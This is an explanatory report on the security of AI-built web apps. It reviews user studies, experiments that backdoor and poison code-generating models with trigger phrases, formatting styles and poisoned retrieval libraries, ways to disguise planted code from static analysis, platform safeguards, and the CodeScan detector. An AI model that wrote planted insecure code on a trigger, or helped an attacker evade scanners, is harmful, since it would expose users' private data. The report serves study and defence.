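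This was a class exercise with nobody's data at stake, and the students may not have thought security mattered. It also had no comparison group using a clean assistant or no assistant. Still, these students had more relevant training than most people who build applications, and many had recently learned about such weaknesses.

Some students trusted code because it ran, and two gave this as their reason for trusting its security. That was a mistake, because an attacker who plants a flaw needs the program to keep running.

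After the experiment, the researchers sent each student a report on the flaws in their code. Of the 21 students whose answers they could compare, 10 had distrusted AI-generated code before and 15 did afterwards. The researchers didn't test whether the students then wrote safer code. The rise in distrust isn't much evidence that they would write safer code, since 28 of 31 distrustful students had failed the first test.

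The survey by Oh and colleagues also suggests that attitudes aren't the main problem. Only 12% of respondents said they often trusted the output of code-generation tools, and none said they always did. Yet in the laboratory, 70% to 90% of the professionals with such a tool accepted the insecure code planted in its output. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people.

In Fawzy and colleagues' survey of vibe coders, doubts about the code were similar at every level of experience, but non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging the code, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand it.

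Professionals seem to check more often because of practice. When the researchers accounted for how much people coded without AI, how long they had been vibe coding and how many hours a week they spent on it, being a professional no longer predicted how often they checked. People who did more coding without AI checked more often. Being a professional can still matter, because coding without AI is a large part of what separates the groups, and nearly half of the non-developers (46%) said they never did it. The result suggests that professionals who hand more of their coding to agents may come to check less, although a survey taken at one time can't establish that.

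It is also unclear what respondents meant by checking. The 45% of professionals who said they always check AI-generated code before using it may have meant that they skim the logic and run the program, as the developers in the laboratory did, and that kind of check rarely finds a security flaw.

*Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which professional developers were confident they could catch flaws in AI-generated code but were worse at identifying risks than they thought.

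### What non-programmers notice

No published study appears to have given non-programmers a poisoned coding tool and measured how many accepted its output. The students in Park and colleagues' experiment are the least expert group known to have used one, and all of them had at least two years of programming experience. Non-programmers would probably accept code with a flaw that doesn't show on the screen, but it is less clear how well they judge the things they can understand.

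Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, studied how people ask for code, the step before judging it. They recruited 67 undergraduates who had never programmed and showed them examples of what a small program should produce from given inputs. The students described the program in English so that a model could write it, and could revise the description if the first attempt failed. The tasks came from introductory programming courses.

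The students had trouble with several aspects of technical communication. They also did worse than the 120 beginners in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with the same design whose participants had taken one programming course. One course therefore seems to help people explain to a model what they want. The difference is probably smaller now, because the models tested date from 2023 or earlier and current ones are much better at working out what a vague request means.

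Feldman and Anderson's experiment provides no evidence about whether people notice faulty code, because the researchers told the students whether the generated code was correct. Otherwise, students who wrongly believed their programs worked would have moved on, and the researchers could not have seen how they would revise their requests. Non-programmers using an app builder have no one to tell them when they have moved on too soon.

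In *IntelliExplain* (2024), Yan, LaToza and Yao tested whether people with limited programming skills could correct a model's mistakes. Participants most often responded to faulty code by pointing out an error and suggesting a fix, but much of this feedback was inaccurate. Others pasted the whole program back and asked the model to find the bug. The participants had some programming knowledge and the mistakes weren't about security, so non-programmers would probably do worse with an insecure program.

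The best direct evidence comes from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). Virk and Liu asked ten people in marketing, sales or business development, none with professional programming or data science experience, to judge eight analyses of sales data. An AI model had written and run the code for each analysis. Participants saw plain-language descriptions of what the code did and the results it produced, and the researchers had corrected any errors in these descriptions.

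The conditions favoured catching mistakes. Every task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it, and the three best performers received a bonus worth 75% of the basic payment. All the participants also knew the subject, as the physiotherapist knows her clinic.

The ten participants still didn't find any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some of the serious ones. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed this, which takes no technical knowledge. In another task, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed that, although holidays are an obvious thing for a marketer to consider.

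The participants were better at spotting something wrong in the description than something missing from it. This is a bad sign for web applications, where the most common serious flaw is a missing rule. An agent's accurate summary of the physiotherapist's booking site might describe the calendar, the form and the reminder emails without mentioning who can read the bookings, so she would have to think to ask about that herself.

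Virk and Liu then repeated the exercise with 18 new participants and divided each description into clear steps. Of the nine people who saw the pricing task in this form, eight noticed that the AI had tested only one price. The format made a large difference only for this fairly obvious flaw. When the researchers also listed two alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed the pricing flaw, possibly because the alternatives were technical and distracting. On four other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help.

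The groups were small, and the study tested errors in a sales analysis rather than security flaws. It also had no comparison group of programmers or data analysts, so it can't show how much worse the business users were than professionals. It does show that people without technical training can catch some mistakes if someone accurately explains the code in terms of their own work. The physiotherapist could not judge `using (true)`, but she would very likely object to "Anyone on the internet can read every booking."

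App builders would have to produce that sentence reliably, and people would have to read it. When Fawzy and colleagues asked an open question in their survey, vibe coders at every level of experience requested this kind of help, such as clear explanations of what the code does and automatic warnings about bugs. Safety and privacy was the least common of the four main themes in their answers. Of the non-developers in that survey, 78% used ChatGPT and fewer than a third had made web or mobile applications, so they may differ from the people who publish applications on Lovable.

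### One person's glance and a team's review

A professional looking quickly at generated code alone is probably only slightly more likely to catch a security flaw than a non-programmer. In the professional study, developers with the code-generation tool did not accept 7 of the 40 planted flaws (18%) and repaired only 3 (8%). In the student study, one person repaired both flaws, for a total of 2 repairs out of 122 chances (2%). If non-programmers catch almost none, the difference is between 2 and 18 percentage points, and 10 is a reasonable guess.

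That estimate applies to flaws that don't affect what the program visibly does, in work where nobody has mentioned security. The difference could be larger for access rules, because choosing an encryption mode requires specialist knowledge, while a web developer who has used Supabase would know what a policy with the condition `true` does if she saw it. None of these experiments tested a missing or overly broad database rule. Professionals can also prevent a flaw without detecting it, as the two students did by asking for a secure encryption mode by name.

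In a team's formal review, a second person who didn't request the code reads it to find faults and can reject it. The team may also run a security scanner or send sensitive changes to a specialist. Oh and colleagues treat such reviews as a possible defence, but their experiment ended when the developer submitted the code. None of the experiments described above with an insecure or poisoned assistant, including theirs, measured how many flaws a later reviewer would have stopped.

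The quiz in Oh and colleagues' survey gives a very rough idea of how often reviewers catch insecure code. About 19% of respondents found the encryption flaw when asked to look for one, and 41% found the key-management flaw. If two reviewers worked independently at those rates, at least one would find the encryption flaw about a third of the time and the key-management flaw about two-thirds of the time. Real reviewers are usually more experienced than the students who made up most of that sample, but nobody tells them that the next few lines contain a flaw, and two colleagues with similar training will tend to miss the same things.

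A careful team review could therefore widen the difference from about 10 percentage points to 30 or more, but only in organisations that do one. Glas and colleagues report that many organisations haven't decided who is responsible for reviewing AI-generated code, and that reviewers can be overwhelmed by the amount of it. Code that a professional publishes alone after a quick look is not much safer than the physiotherapist's. If she paid a competent reviewer to examine her site before it opened, it might well be safer than the professional's.

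## Experiments on poisoning models that write code

The professionals who accepted insecure code in the laboratory were using a model that the researchers had poisoned themselves. A real attacker usually has to get the insecure behaviour into a model that another organisation trains, and the behaviour has to last until the model reaches users.

### How planted examples change a model

A language model learns to write code by predicting what comes next in existing text. Each example slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the same continuation becomes more likely after similar text. If most booking sites in the training data have a rule that lets patients read only their own rows, the model will usually write that rule. If an attacker adds enough examples in which the rule for patient bookings is `true`, the model will write `true` more often.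 Training adjusts the parameters in the same way for ordinary and planted examples, because it optimizes for accurate prediction rather than security.

An attacker who wants the model to write insecure code only in certain cases can supply paired training files. Files with a trigger contain the insecure code, and similar files without it contain the secure code. The model learns to rely on the trigger because it is the best clue to which version comes next. The model's answers to requests without the trigger hardly change.

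*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also describes attacks that work without a trigger, on any ordinary request for the relevant kind of code. Such an attack reaches more users, but it also shows up whenever someone tests the model on that kind of code.

Attackers can poison a model that writes code in two ways. In data poisoning, they can only plant files among the text that a developer collects for training. In model poisoning, they train or alter the model itself and then distribute it.

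### From a named target to disguised code

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, pioneered these attacks on code completion. They trained two completion models on 2,800 popular repositories plus planted files that used insecure settings, such as the ECB encryption mode. The model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, never made ECB its top suggestion before the attack but did so in every test afterwards. Its accuracy on other code stayed about the same. The second model, which had an older design, never made ECB its top suggestion but learned to suggest an obsolete security protocol.

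The study's main advance was an attack aimed at one project or developer. The trigger was text already found throughout the target's files, such as the project's name or a line crediting the author, so the attacker didn't need to alter what the victim typed. With data poisoning, ECB became the top suggestion in about 50% of tests on the targeted projects, but also in 22% of tests on other projects. When the researchers instead trained the finished model directly on planted files, which requires greater access, the rates were 74% on targeted projects and 0.3% on others.

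A company could have found these planted files by static analysis, in which a program searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) made the insecure code harder to detect by hiding it in comments and similar notes, which static analysis usually skips but language models train on. Their second attack, also called TrojanPuzzle, left out the most suspicious part of the insecure line as well. The planted examples taught the model to fill the gap with a word from elsewhere in the file, so it could write the whole line when a user's file contained the missing word.

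The researchers asked a small model for ten ways to continue each unfinished file and counted a success if at least one contained the planted flaw. Averaged over four kinds of weakness, the attack succeeded for 42% of files when the insecure code was in plain view, 41% when it was hidden in comments, and 20% when part of it was missing. Before any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset), the rate would have been about 4%. A user who sees only one suggestion would see the planted flaw less often.

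These attacks relied on ordinary web programming. One targeted files that display a page with Flask, a Python toolkit for web applications, and 98% of such files already contained the word the attack needed. This attack was the hardest of the four to carry out. The researchers think this is because the insecure line was rare, appearing only seven times in 18,310 public repositories. On that reasoning, `using (true)` would be fairly easy to plant, because it is a legitimate rule for a public table and will have appeared often in a model's training data.

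*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack that can evade static analysis both when a company cleans its training data and when a user checks the finished code. In one test, the researchers collected 400 suggestions for files that contained the trigger. After one pass through the training data, 178 were insecure, and after three passes, 123 were. Without the trigger, two suggestions were insecure after one pass and none after three. An older attack with undisguised code produced 154 insecure suggestions after one pass, but the static analysis tools caught all of them.

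The disguise worked less well for some flaws. One analyser, CodeQL, still caught 38% of the disguised versions of one of the 15 flaws tested. Both this study and TrojanPuzzle reported the best result from three settings for the randomness of the model's output, so typical rates would be lower.

An attacker who poisons a model may not need to disguise the insecure code it writes for the clinic's database, because static analysis may not be able to determine from the code whether a table was meant to be public.

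### Formatting style as a trigger

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used code formatting as a trigger, which users are unlikely to notice. Many programmers run a formatter, a program that rearranges spaces and line breaks to fit a consistent style without changing what the code does. The poisoned model wrote insecure code when the surrounding file was in the style of Yapf, a Python formatter, so developers could trigger the attack through their own editor's formatting.

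The researchers poisoned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, for each of five kinds of weakness. The table shows how often each copy wrote vulnerable code when the trigger was present.

| Weakness | Scripts an AI wrote for the test | Real scripts for a related task | Real scripts in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checking of input | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
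| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (a stranger's code runs in a visitor's browser) | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

On the same real scripts, the original model wrote vulnerable code at most 4.2% of the time. The often-quoted 95% is for one weakness, on scripts similar to those the attacker trained with. The rates for real scripts in general are lower, probably partly because many scripts have no natural place for the flaw. For example, a script that never uses a database has little room for SQL injection.

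The poisoned models lost some general ability. The paper's summary puts the loss on two standard programming tests at under 5%, but the detailed results show larger drops. The version behind the 95% figure fell by 5.4 points on one test and 6.9 on the other, and the SQL injection version fell by 11.6 points on one of them. Someone who compared a poisoned model with the original might notice the loss, but someone who only downloaded the poisoned one would see a capable programming model.

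Asking the poisoned model for secure code didn't help. When the researchers added an instruction that the code must be free of the targeted weakness, the rate of vulnerable code changed by less than half a percentage point for every weakness. In unpoisoned models, by contrast, a single sentence about security greatly reduced accidental flaws. However, the instruction also made almost no difference to the poisoned model when the trigger was absent, so it may have ignored such instructions generally.

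This attacker has far more access than someone who plants files in public code. They take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tune it first to recognise formatting styles and then to link one of those styles to insecure code. They then publish the model on a site such as Hugging Face, advertise it as secure and wait for developers to adopt it. The physiotherapist would be at risk from this attack only if her app builder ran on a model poisoned this way.

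### How many planted examples an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean planting an unrealistic amount of text. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

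They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, so that a poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

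An outsider could plausibly plant that much. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset, more than a thousand times that share.

But the planted behaviour was gibberish, which is easier to produce than insecure code that works and fits the user's project. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, while measuring insecure code reliably would have required further training. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for code, and notes that earlier researchers found backdoors in code harder to create.

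Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data for two behaviours other than producing gibberish. They trained one model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned others to comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. None of these tests involved insecure code.

The experiments on code used quite different amounts, and they gave the attacker different kinds of access.

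| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Amount planted | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, data poisoning | Files in the training data | 800 to 6,000 files per attack | Weak encryption settings |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Files in the fine-tuning data | 160 of 80,000 files | Insecure web and database code |
| Tran and colleagues | The whole of the fine-tuning | 13,638 to 32,706 examples per weakness, about half of them insecure | One chosen kind of insecure code |
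| Souly and colleagues, main experiment | Documents in the pretraining data | 250 documents | Gibberish |

The figures for code are amounts that worked, not the minimum amounts needed. The table does not show that 250 files on GitHub would be enough to make a commercial model write open database rules.

Anthropic argues that getting chosen material into the training data is harder for an attacker than producing the required number of poisoned documents. Someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer. Public code may be easier to exploit, since anyone can publish a repository. Model developers have often chosen repositories by their popularity on GitHub, and Schuster and colleagues found that 600 "stars" from users were enough to put a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python in a 2020 archive. Attackers can inflate these ratings with fake accounts.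 Commercial developers may select and filter code much more carefully now.

### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

After pretraining, a commercial developer trains a model further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and perform well on tasks such as programming. A behaviour planted in pretraining has to survive this training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted behaviours survive a realistic version of it, but they did continue training their language-switching models on clean text, which slowly weakened the attack. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the data.

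Other results suggest that planted behaviour can fade. In one TrojanPuzzle test, the success rate fell from 52.5% after two passes through the fine-tuning data to 17.5% after ten, even though the planted files were still in the data. Schuster and colleagues removed the ECB attack from their GPT-2 model by deleting the least active parts of its final layer and retraining it on clean code. The repair lowered accuracy on ordinary completions by up to 2.3 percentage points.

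Tran and colleagues' attack survived further training better. They fine-tuned smaller, 7-billion-parameter poisoned models on 8,000 secure scripts. When the trigger was present, the rate of vulnerable code stayed at about 98% for poor input checking, but fell from 91% to 82% for command injection and from 72% to 60% for SQL injection. This is good evidence that a company can't make an untrusted model safe with a little extra training. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour planted in pretraining, because the attacker had planted thousands of examples at the end of training and the clean fine-tuning was small compared with what a large developer does.

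### Poisoning what the model looks up

An attacker can also poison a model's reference material without changing the model. Some coding systems search a library of example code for each request and add the closest matches to the model's input. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) added 85 insecure examples in Java and C to a library of about 12,000, one for each programming task they expected a user to request. Every planted example appeared among the top three results for its task. Depending on the model, 80% to 93% of the attacks led to code with the chosen weakness, and 40% to 71% still did when a defence added security advice to the request.

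This attack needs only one example per task and doesn't have to persist through later training. But it works only if the victim copies the planted example into its library, and removing the example ends the attack. It would matter for an app builder whose agent uses a library of public code.

### How far the results carry over to app builders

None of these experiments used an app builder. The model most like the commercial ones behind app builders was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. It learned both to switch language and to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. A commercial model can therefore acquire a backdoor, but the researchers supplied all the fine-tuning data and changed only their own version. Tran and colleagues poisoned a 70-billion-parameter model to write insecure code, also by fine-tuning it themselves.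 An attacker who wanted to reach Replit's users through its default model would have to get planted material into OpenAI's own training, which is much harder and which none of these experiments attempted.

If such an attack succeeded, one poisoned model could affect customers of several app builders. But Replit's agent can switch models and Lovable divides the work among several models, so the poisoned model might generate the calendar display while another generated the database rules.

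Users of app builders also type no code, whereas most of the attacks on code completion used triggers in a programmer's file. The physiotherapist could still supply a trigger in words. Tran and colleagues used a formatting style as the trigger in their own attack and, for comparison, tested a fixed trigger of the kind earlier researchers had used. With the fixed trigger present, the model wrote code with poor input checking in 84% of the artificial tests but only 7% of tests on real scripts in general. A fixed trigger is also easier to plant than a topic. People who run clinics might write "patients", "clients" or "people who book", and the model would have to treat these as the same trigger. The experiments described here did not test whether such varied wording could trigger insecure code.

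The text that a platform adds to each request could also serve as a trigger. If it included the platform's name or distinctive instructions, a poisoned model could detect requests from that platform's users, much as Schuster and colleagues' model detected files from a particular project. This hasn't been tested in an app builder either.

A trigger in code could also appear without the user typing any code. After the agent writes the first page of the clinic's site, the code it wrote becomes part of the context for the next page. If that code contained the trigger, it would set off the attack.

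Schuster and colleagues noticed that once a file contained one choice of encryption mode, the model tended to suggest the same mode again. This repetition could spread a flaw through a project. An agent that wrote an open access rule for one database table might copy it to others, or it might find the mistake while reviewing its work and fix it. The experiments on code completion measured single completions, so they can't show which is more likely over a whole project.

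Most vibe-coded applications share a few technologies, which should help an attacker because the same surrounding code recurs in thousands of projects. The high success rates on ordinary Flask code partly support this. But the attacks on code completion used Python, and CodePoisonRAG used Java and C. None of these experiments covered TypeScript, the usual language of vibe-coded applications, or row-level database rules.

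Popular technologies may also make some attacks harder. The 250 planted documents trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and clean text would rarely contain that phrase, so it offered few counterexamples. If an attacker wanted a model to write open rules in every Supabase project, without a trigger, the planted examples would compete with all the sound rules in the training data. The finding that clean data hardly dilutes an attack may not apply in that case.

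### Evidence from real systems

None of the studies in this section identifies a real app builder that ran on a poisoned model. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted data to a finished model in use. The incident reports and audits of vibe-coded applications described earlier don't trace any flaw to poisoning either.

Those investigations are only weak evidence that such an attack hasn't happened, because they were not designed to find one. Deng and colleagues sorted the flaws in 200 applications into eight causes, none of which was deliberate planting. They would probably have counted a planted open access rule as a "hidden security rule" that the agent had missed. A large number of open databases isn't evidence of an attack either, because unpoisoned models often leave out access rules.

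Even finding a trigger would not prove that someone had planted it. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for trigger-like behaviour in six code models with no planted backdoor and found it was common. A variable name that happened to accompany one answer in the training data could push a model towards that answer. Most of their tasks involved judging, finding or describing existing code, and these accidental triggers were weaker than planted ones. Still, an investigator who found that a model wrote worse rules for clinics than for shops would need more evidence to show that someone had caused it. The best evidence would be the planted files, but an app builder that uses another company's model normally can't search that model's training data.

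## Automatic checks and safe defaults in place of a reviewer

The companies behind the physiotherapist's site could do some of the reviewing that she can't. They can keep data private until someone grants access to it, scan the site when she publishes, have a second model read the code, watch for new problems afterwards, and repair a fault in every customer's application at once. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the database service Supabase now do each of these to some extent. They document these measures in detail, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of how many flaws their current checks catch.

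### Closed until somebody opens it

A safe default protects people who have never heard of the setting. Lovable made the code and chats of new projects private by default, but at first it kept existing public projects public. It began making those private too on 22 April 2026, two days after the dispute over exposed chats, according to Lovable's *Project visibility*. Published sites have a separate setting and are still public by default, according to Lovable's *Can I restrict who can access my published app?*

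According to Replit's *Private deployments*, sites from an organisation's workspace are private by default, while those from a personal workspace are public. People working alone therefore get the more open setting, though they are the least likely to have a colleague to check the site.

Publishing apps privately by default would have prevented many of the exposures Red Access found, since those were often internal tools that anyone could open. It can't protect the clinic, because patients have to reach the booking page. For a public site, the important default is the access setting on the database table.

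In 2026, Supabase began phasing out automatic access to new database tables. Its databases have two layers of protection. A grant determines whether a type of caller can use a table at all, and row-level rules determine which rows that caller gets. Supabase used to issue the grants automatically, so browser code could reach every new table immediately. Supabase explains in *Tables not exposed to data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) that this made sense when a human reviewed each change to the database and turned on row-level security. Now agents create many of the tables, often with nobody reading the changes. Supabase began withholding the grants in new projects on 30 May and scheduled the same change for existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their grants, so the change does not protect tables that were already open.

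The default also protects a table only until an agent grants access to it. When a request fails because a grant is missing, Supabase returns an error with the command that would add it, so that an agent can correct itself. If the clinic's page requested bookings before anyone had logged in, the suggested command would give read access to `anon`, the role for visitors without a login. If an agent ran it without turning on row-level security, strangers could read every booking, as under the old default, though they could no longer change or delete any. Supabase tells users to add the grant, row-level security and policies together, and offers instructions for agents that include all three. Exposing a table now takes an explicit command, which should make exposure rarer, but Supabase gives no figures.

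A stricter option turns on row-level security for every new table, however the agent creates it. Visitors then get no rows until someone writes a policy. Supabase introduced a one-click setup for this in 2025 (Supabase, 2026), but the project's owner has to know about it.

### What happens at publication

Since 1 June 2026, Lovable has run a 10-to-15-second scan whenever someone publishes an application (Lovable (2026), *How Lovable protects your apps automatically*). The scan checks the database rules, looks for packages with known vulnerabilities, and flags tools that the application offers to AI assistants without requiring a login, but it doesn't read the application's own code. It would catch both simple mistakes the clinic's agent might make: a table with no row-level rules and a policy that gives everyone access.

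A warning doesn't usually stop the site from going live. When a project that uses Lovable's built-in database has critical findings, Lovable shows a dialog with buttons to review them, try to fix them or "Publish anyway". Lovable's *Privacy and security settings* recommends that every workspace block publication in such cases, but the block is on by default only for new Enterprise workspaces, so the physiotherapist's account would not have it.

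| | Lovable | Replit | Base44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at publication | Scans database rules and packages | Runs a security scan | Shows whether the last scan found risks or is out of date |
| Whether a critical finding stops publication | Only if the block is on | Only if the block is on | No |
| AI review of the application's code | Free, on request | Paid plans, on request | Builder plan and above, as part of a scan |

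The Handelsblatt analysis is the closest thing to an outside test of Lovable's scan. But its published results don't separate sites launched before June 2026 from those launched after, so they can't show whether the automatic scan helped.

### A rule can exist and still be wrong

Suppose the clinic's database stores each user's role in a table of profiles. Staff should see every booking, and all users should be able to correct their own name and phone number. The agent writes two policies:

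```sql
create policy "staff read every booking"
on bookings for select
using (exists (
  select 1 from profiles
  where id = auth.uid() and role = 'staff'
));

create policy "users edit their own profile"
on profiles for update
using (auth.uid() = id);
```

Both tables have row-level security turned on, and neither policy has the condition `true`. Each policy also does what its name suggests. But Ana can send a request that changes the role in her own profile from "patient" to "staff". The second policy allows this because the row is hers. She then requests the bookings, and the database returns all 400.

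A scan that checks only whether rules exist, or whether one gives everyone access, would pass this site. Lovable warns that a combination of rules can expose data even when each looks fine on its own. Base44's *Running a security scan* describes almost the same flaw, in which users could change a "company" field to read another company's records. Base44 now looks for it by listing every user-editable profile field that an access rule depends on.

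Testing the rules is better than reading them, but only if the tester tries an action that exposes the flaw. Supabase added a tool in April that runs read queries as any role and shows which policies apply, according to its *Changelog* (2026). If the physiotherapist ran a query as Ana, she would get one booking back and conclude that the rules worked. The tool wouldn't reveal the flaw, because it doesn't make edits and the flaw appears only after Ana edits her profile.

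### Warnings that the maker can't judge

App builders leave the maker to decide what to do about each warning. In Lovable's *Security view*, every finding comes with a plain-language explanation of what could happen. The maker can ask for a fix, or ignore the finding and give a reason, such as "This is intended" or "This is wrong". The physiotherapist knows whether she meant strangers to read her bookings, but she can't judge whether the scanner is wrong about a login function. Lovable also tells her to review the changes after a fix, which she lacks the skill to do.

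Fixes can also have side effects. Base44 warns that tightening permissions may break a page where visitors look up a booking without logging in. The physiotherapist would notice immediately and would probably ask the agent to make the page work again, which could expose the table again. Base44 therefore offers her a ready-written request to repair the page while keeping the records private. This is a good safeguard because she sees it when she is most likely to undo the fix. She can also restore the version from before the fix, which would make the page work again but also expose the records.

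Too many warnings can also be a problem. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, ran one AI-based scanner on seven prototypes of between 500 and 6,000 lines of code. It reported 970 issues, or about 139 per prototype, and rated 801 of them high severity. Even an experienced developer would struggle to go through that many, and a non-programmer can only fix or ignore them all.

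Lovable records which findings a maker has dismissed and why, to reduce repeated warnings. The company says this cut ignored findings by about 20% in its own tests, which could mean the warnings became more relevant. But the scanner and the coding agent both use the record, so if the physiotherapist wrongly marks an open table as intended, her mistake could affect later scans and code.

### A second model that reads the code

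Lovable's advanced checks have an AI model read the whole application. The model looks at whether the server code follows the same ownership rules as the database, and whether administrator functions check the user's role as well as the login. It could find a server that returns booking 57 to any patient who asks, which the quick scan can't. The checks are free and take at most 15 minutes, but they generally run only on request, except on Enterprise plans, which can schedule them. The physiotherapist would get this review only if she knew that the quick scan had skipped the code.

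Replit's *Agent security scans* describes a more elaborate process. The agent maps the addresses at which the application answers requests and the paths data takes through it, then works out what an attacker might want. It runs static analysis tools such as Semgrep and assesses their findings based on what the application does. Replit says even this is not a complete security review.

At Base44, an AI model can also dismiss a warning. When the maker asks for a fix to a code issue, the model first assesses whether anyone could exploit it. If the model classifies the issue as not exploitable, it removes the warning, and the maker can't restore it from the security page. This spares non-programmers some false alarms, but if the model is wrong, they have no other reviewer to catch the error.

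The repair may be faulty as well. In an August 2026 study reported by Hyrax, a software vendor, 1Password's research laboratory had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six newly disclosed vulnerabilities, and graded 6,080 repairs. When a repair required complex changes to the program's logic, 53.9% of the attempts looked like fixes but contained defects. A missing database rule is usually easier to repair, so the rate for the clinic should be lower, but the risk is still a good reason to scan again after every fix.

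AI agents can also attack the running site as an intruder would. Lovable offers such tests through Aikido, a security company that bills for them separately, and Replit has its own version. Every problem that Aikido's test reports comes from an attack that worked, so the physiotherapist wouldn't have to decide whether it was real. These tests can also find faults that a reading of the code misses. Hyrax describes a test of a multiplayer game that found a way to crash matches by flooding an address with requests, which the code scan had not flagged. An agent with a patient's account could discover Ana's trick if it tried editing the profile first.

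### After release

An application can become unsafe without anyone changing it, because researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in the packages it uses. Replit's *Project Security Center* describes free scans that check each project's packages for newly published vulnerabilities. Another service, Auto-Protect, has an agent prepare and test an update, then emails the owner. It is off by default, costs the same as other agent work and covers only packages.

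Replit (2026) announced that Auto-Protect "patches critical vulnerabilities automatically", but the owner still has to approve each patch and publish the site again. A professional can use the approval step to catch an update that would break something. The physiotherapist can't assess the update, so her approval only adds delay, and the site stays vulnerable if she misses the email. Replit would probably serve her better by automatically publishing small package updates that pass the tests and letting her reverse them.

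Supabase emails owners when a table has no row-level security, and sends organisations a weekly summary of other risky settings. Both reach people who never open the dashboard. But these alerts are about how the database is set up, so the physiotherapist would not learn from them that someone had copied her bookings.

The most helpful fixes for non-programmers are those that require no action from them. When a secret Supabase key in the newer format appears in a public GitHub repository, Supabase revokes it and notifies the owner. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) set 8 April as the cutoff for using a project's public key to download a list of all its tables and columns. This change slows an attacker's search but doesn't restrict access to any table, and the browser code still contains the names of the tables it uses.

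Platforms avoid larger repairs of this kind because such changes could break working sites. Closing every existing table, for example, would also close those meant to be public. Base44 similarly updates the standard packages for new applications but leaves older applications on their old versions until the owner acts. The oldest applications, which their makers may have forgotten, therefore benefit least from safer defaults.

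### Which checks would catch a planted flaw

A check on the finished application can catch a flaw regardless of its cause. If a poisoned model wrote `using (true)` for the bookings, Lovable's quick scan should flag it just as it would flag an accidental mistake. By default, Replit also blocks packages known to be malicious before an agent can install them.

But an attacker can choose a flaw that gets past the checks. He could build test applications with different insecure rules, scan them for free on Lovable, and plant a flaw that raised no warning, such as the pair of rules that lets Ana become staff. Closed tables wouldn't stop him either, because the planted code could grant access to them. Researchers have disguised payloads to evade static analysis. A test that attacks the running site is harder to evade, because disguising the code doesn't stop a stranger from getting the data.

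### Scanning a model for poisoning

Someone could instead test the model before it writes anything for customers. In March 2026, Yan and colleagues presented CodeScan, which checks a model for planted behaviour without access to its parameters, its training data or the attacker's trigger. CodeScan relies on the fact that poisoned models, given the first word or symbol of the planted code, tend to complete the rest even if the trigger is absent.

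The person running the scan first chooses a kind of weakness and collects 20 unfinished pieces of code, each cut off just before a line where that weakness could occur. CodeScan adds the same candidate token (a word or part of a word) to the end of all 20, and the model continues each one. CodeScan repeats this for every token in a large vocabulary.

CodeScan then compares the structure of the continuations line by line, replacing the names and values that vary between them with placeholders. A structure counts as a dominant pattern if more than five of a token's 20 continuations share it and it is at least twice as common as the next. For example, a structure shared by 14 continuations would qualify if no other occurred more than three times. If the groups had eight, seven and five members, CodeScan would move on to the next token. Ordinary code can be repetitive too, so another model, GPT-5-mini,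 checks each dominant pattern for the chosen weakness. CodeScan classifies the tested model as poisoned only if GPT-5-mini finds that weakness.

Comparing the structure of continuations worked much better than looking for the same wording, as an earlier tool, BAIT, does. When the researchers supplied the correct first token, CodeScan recovered the planted code from 82 of 84 poisoned models and BAIT recovered it from 36.

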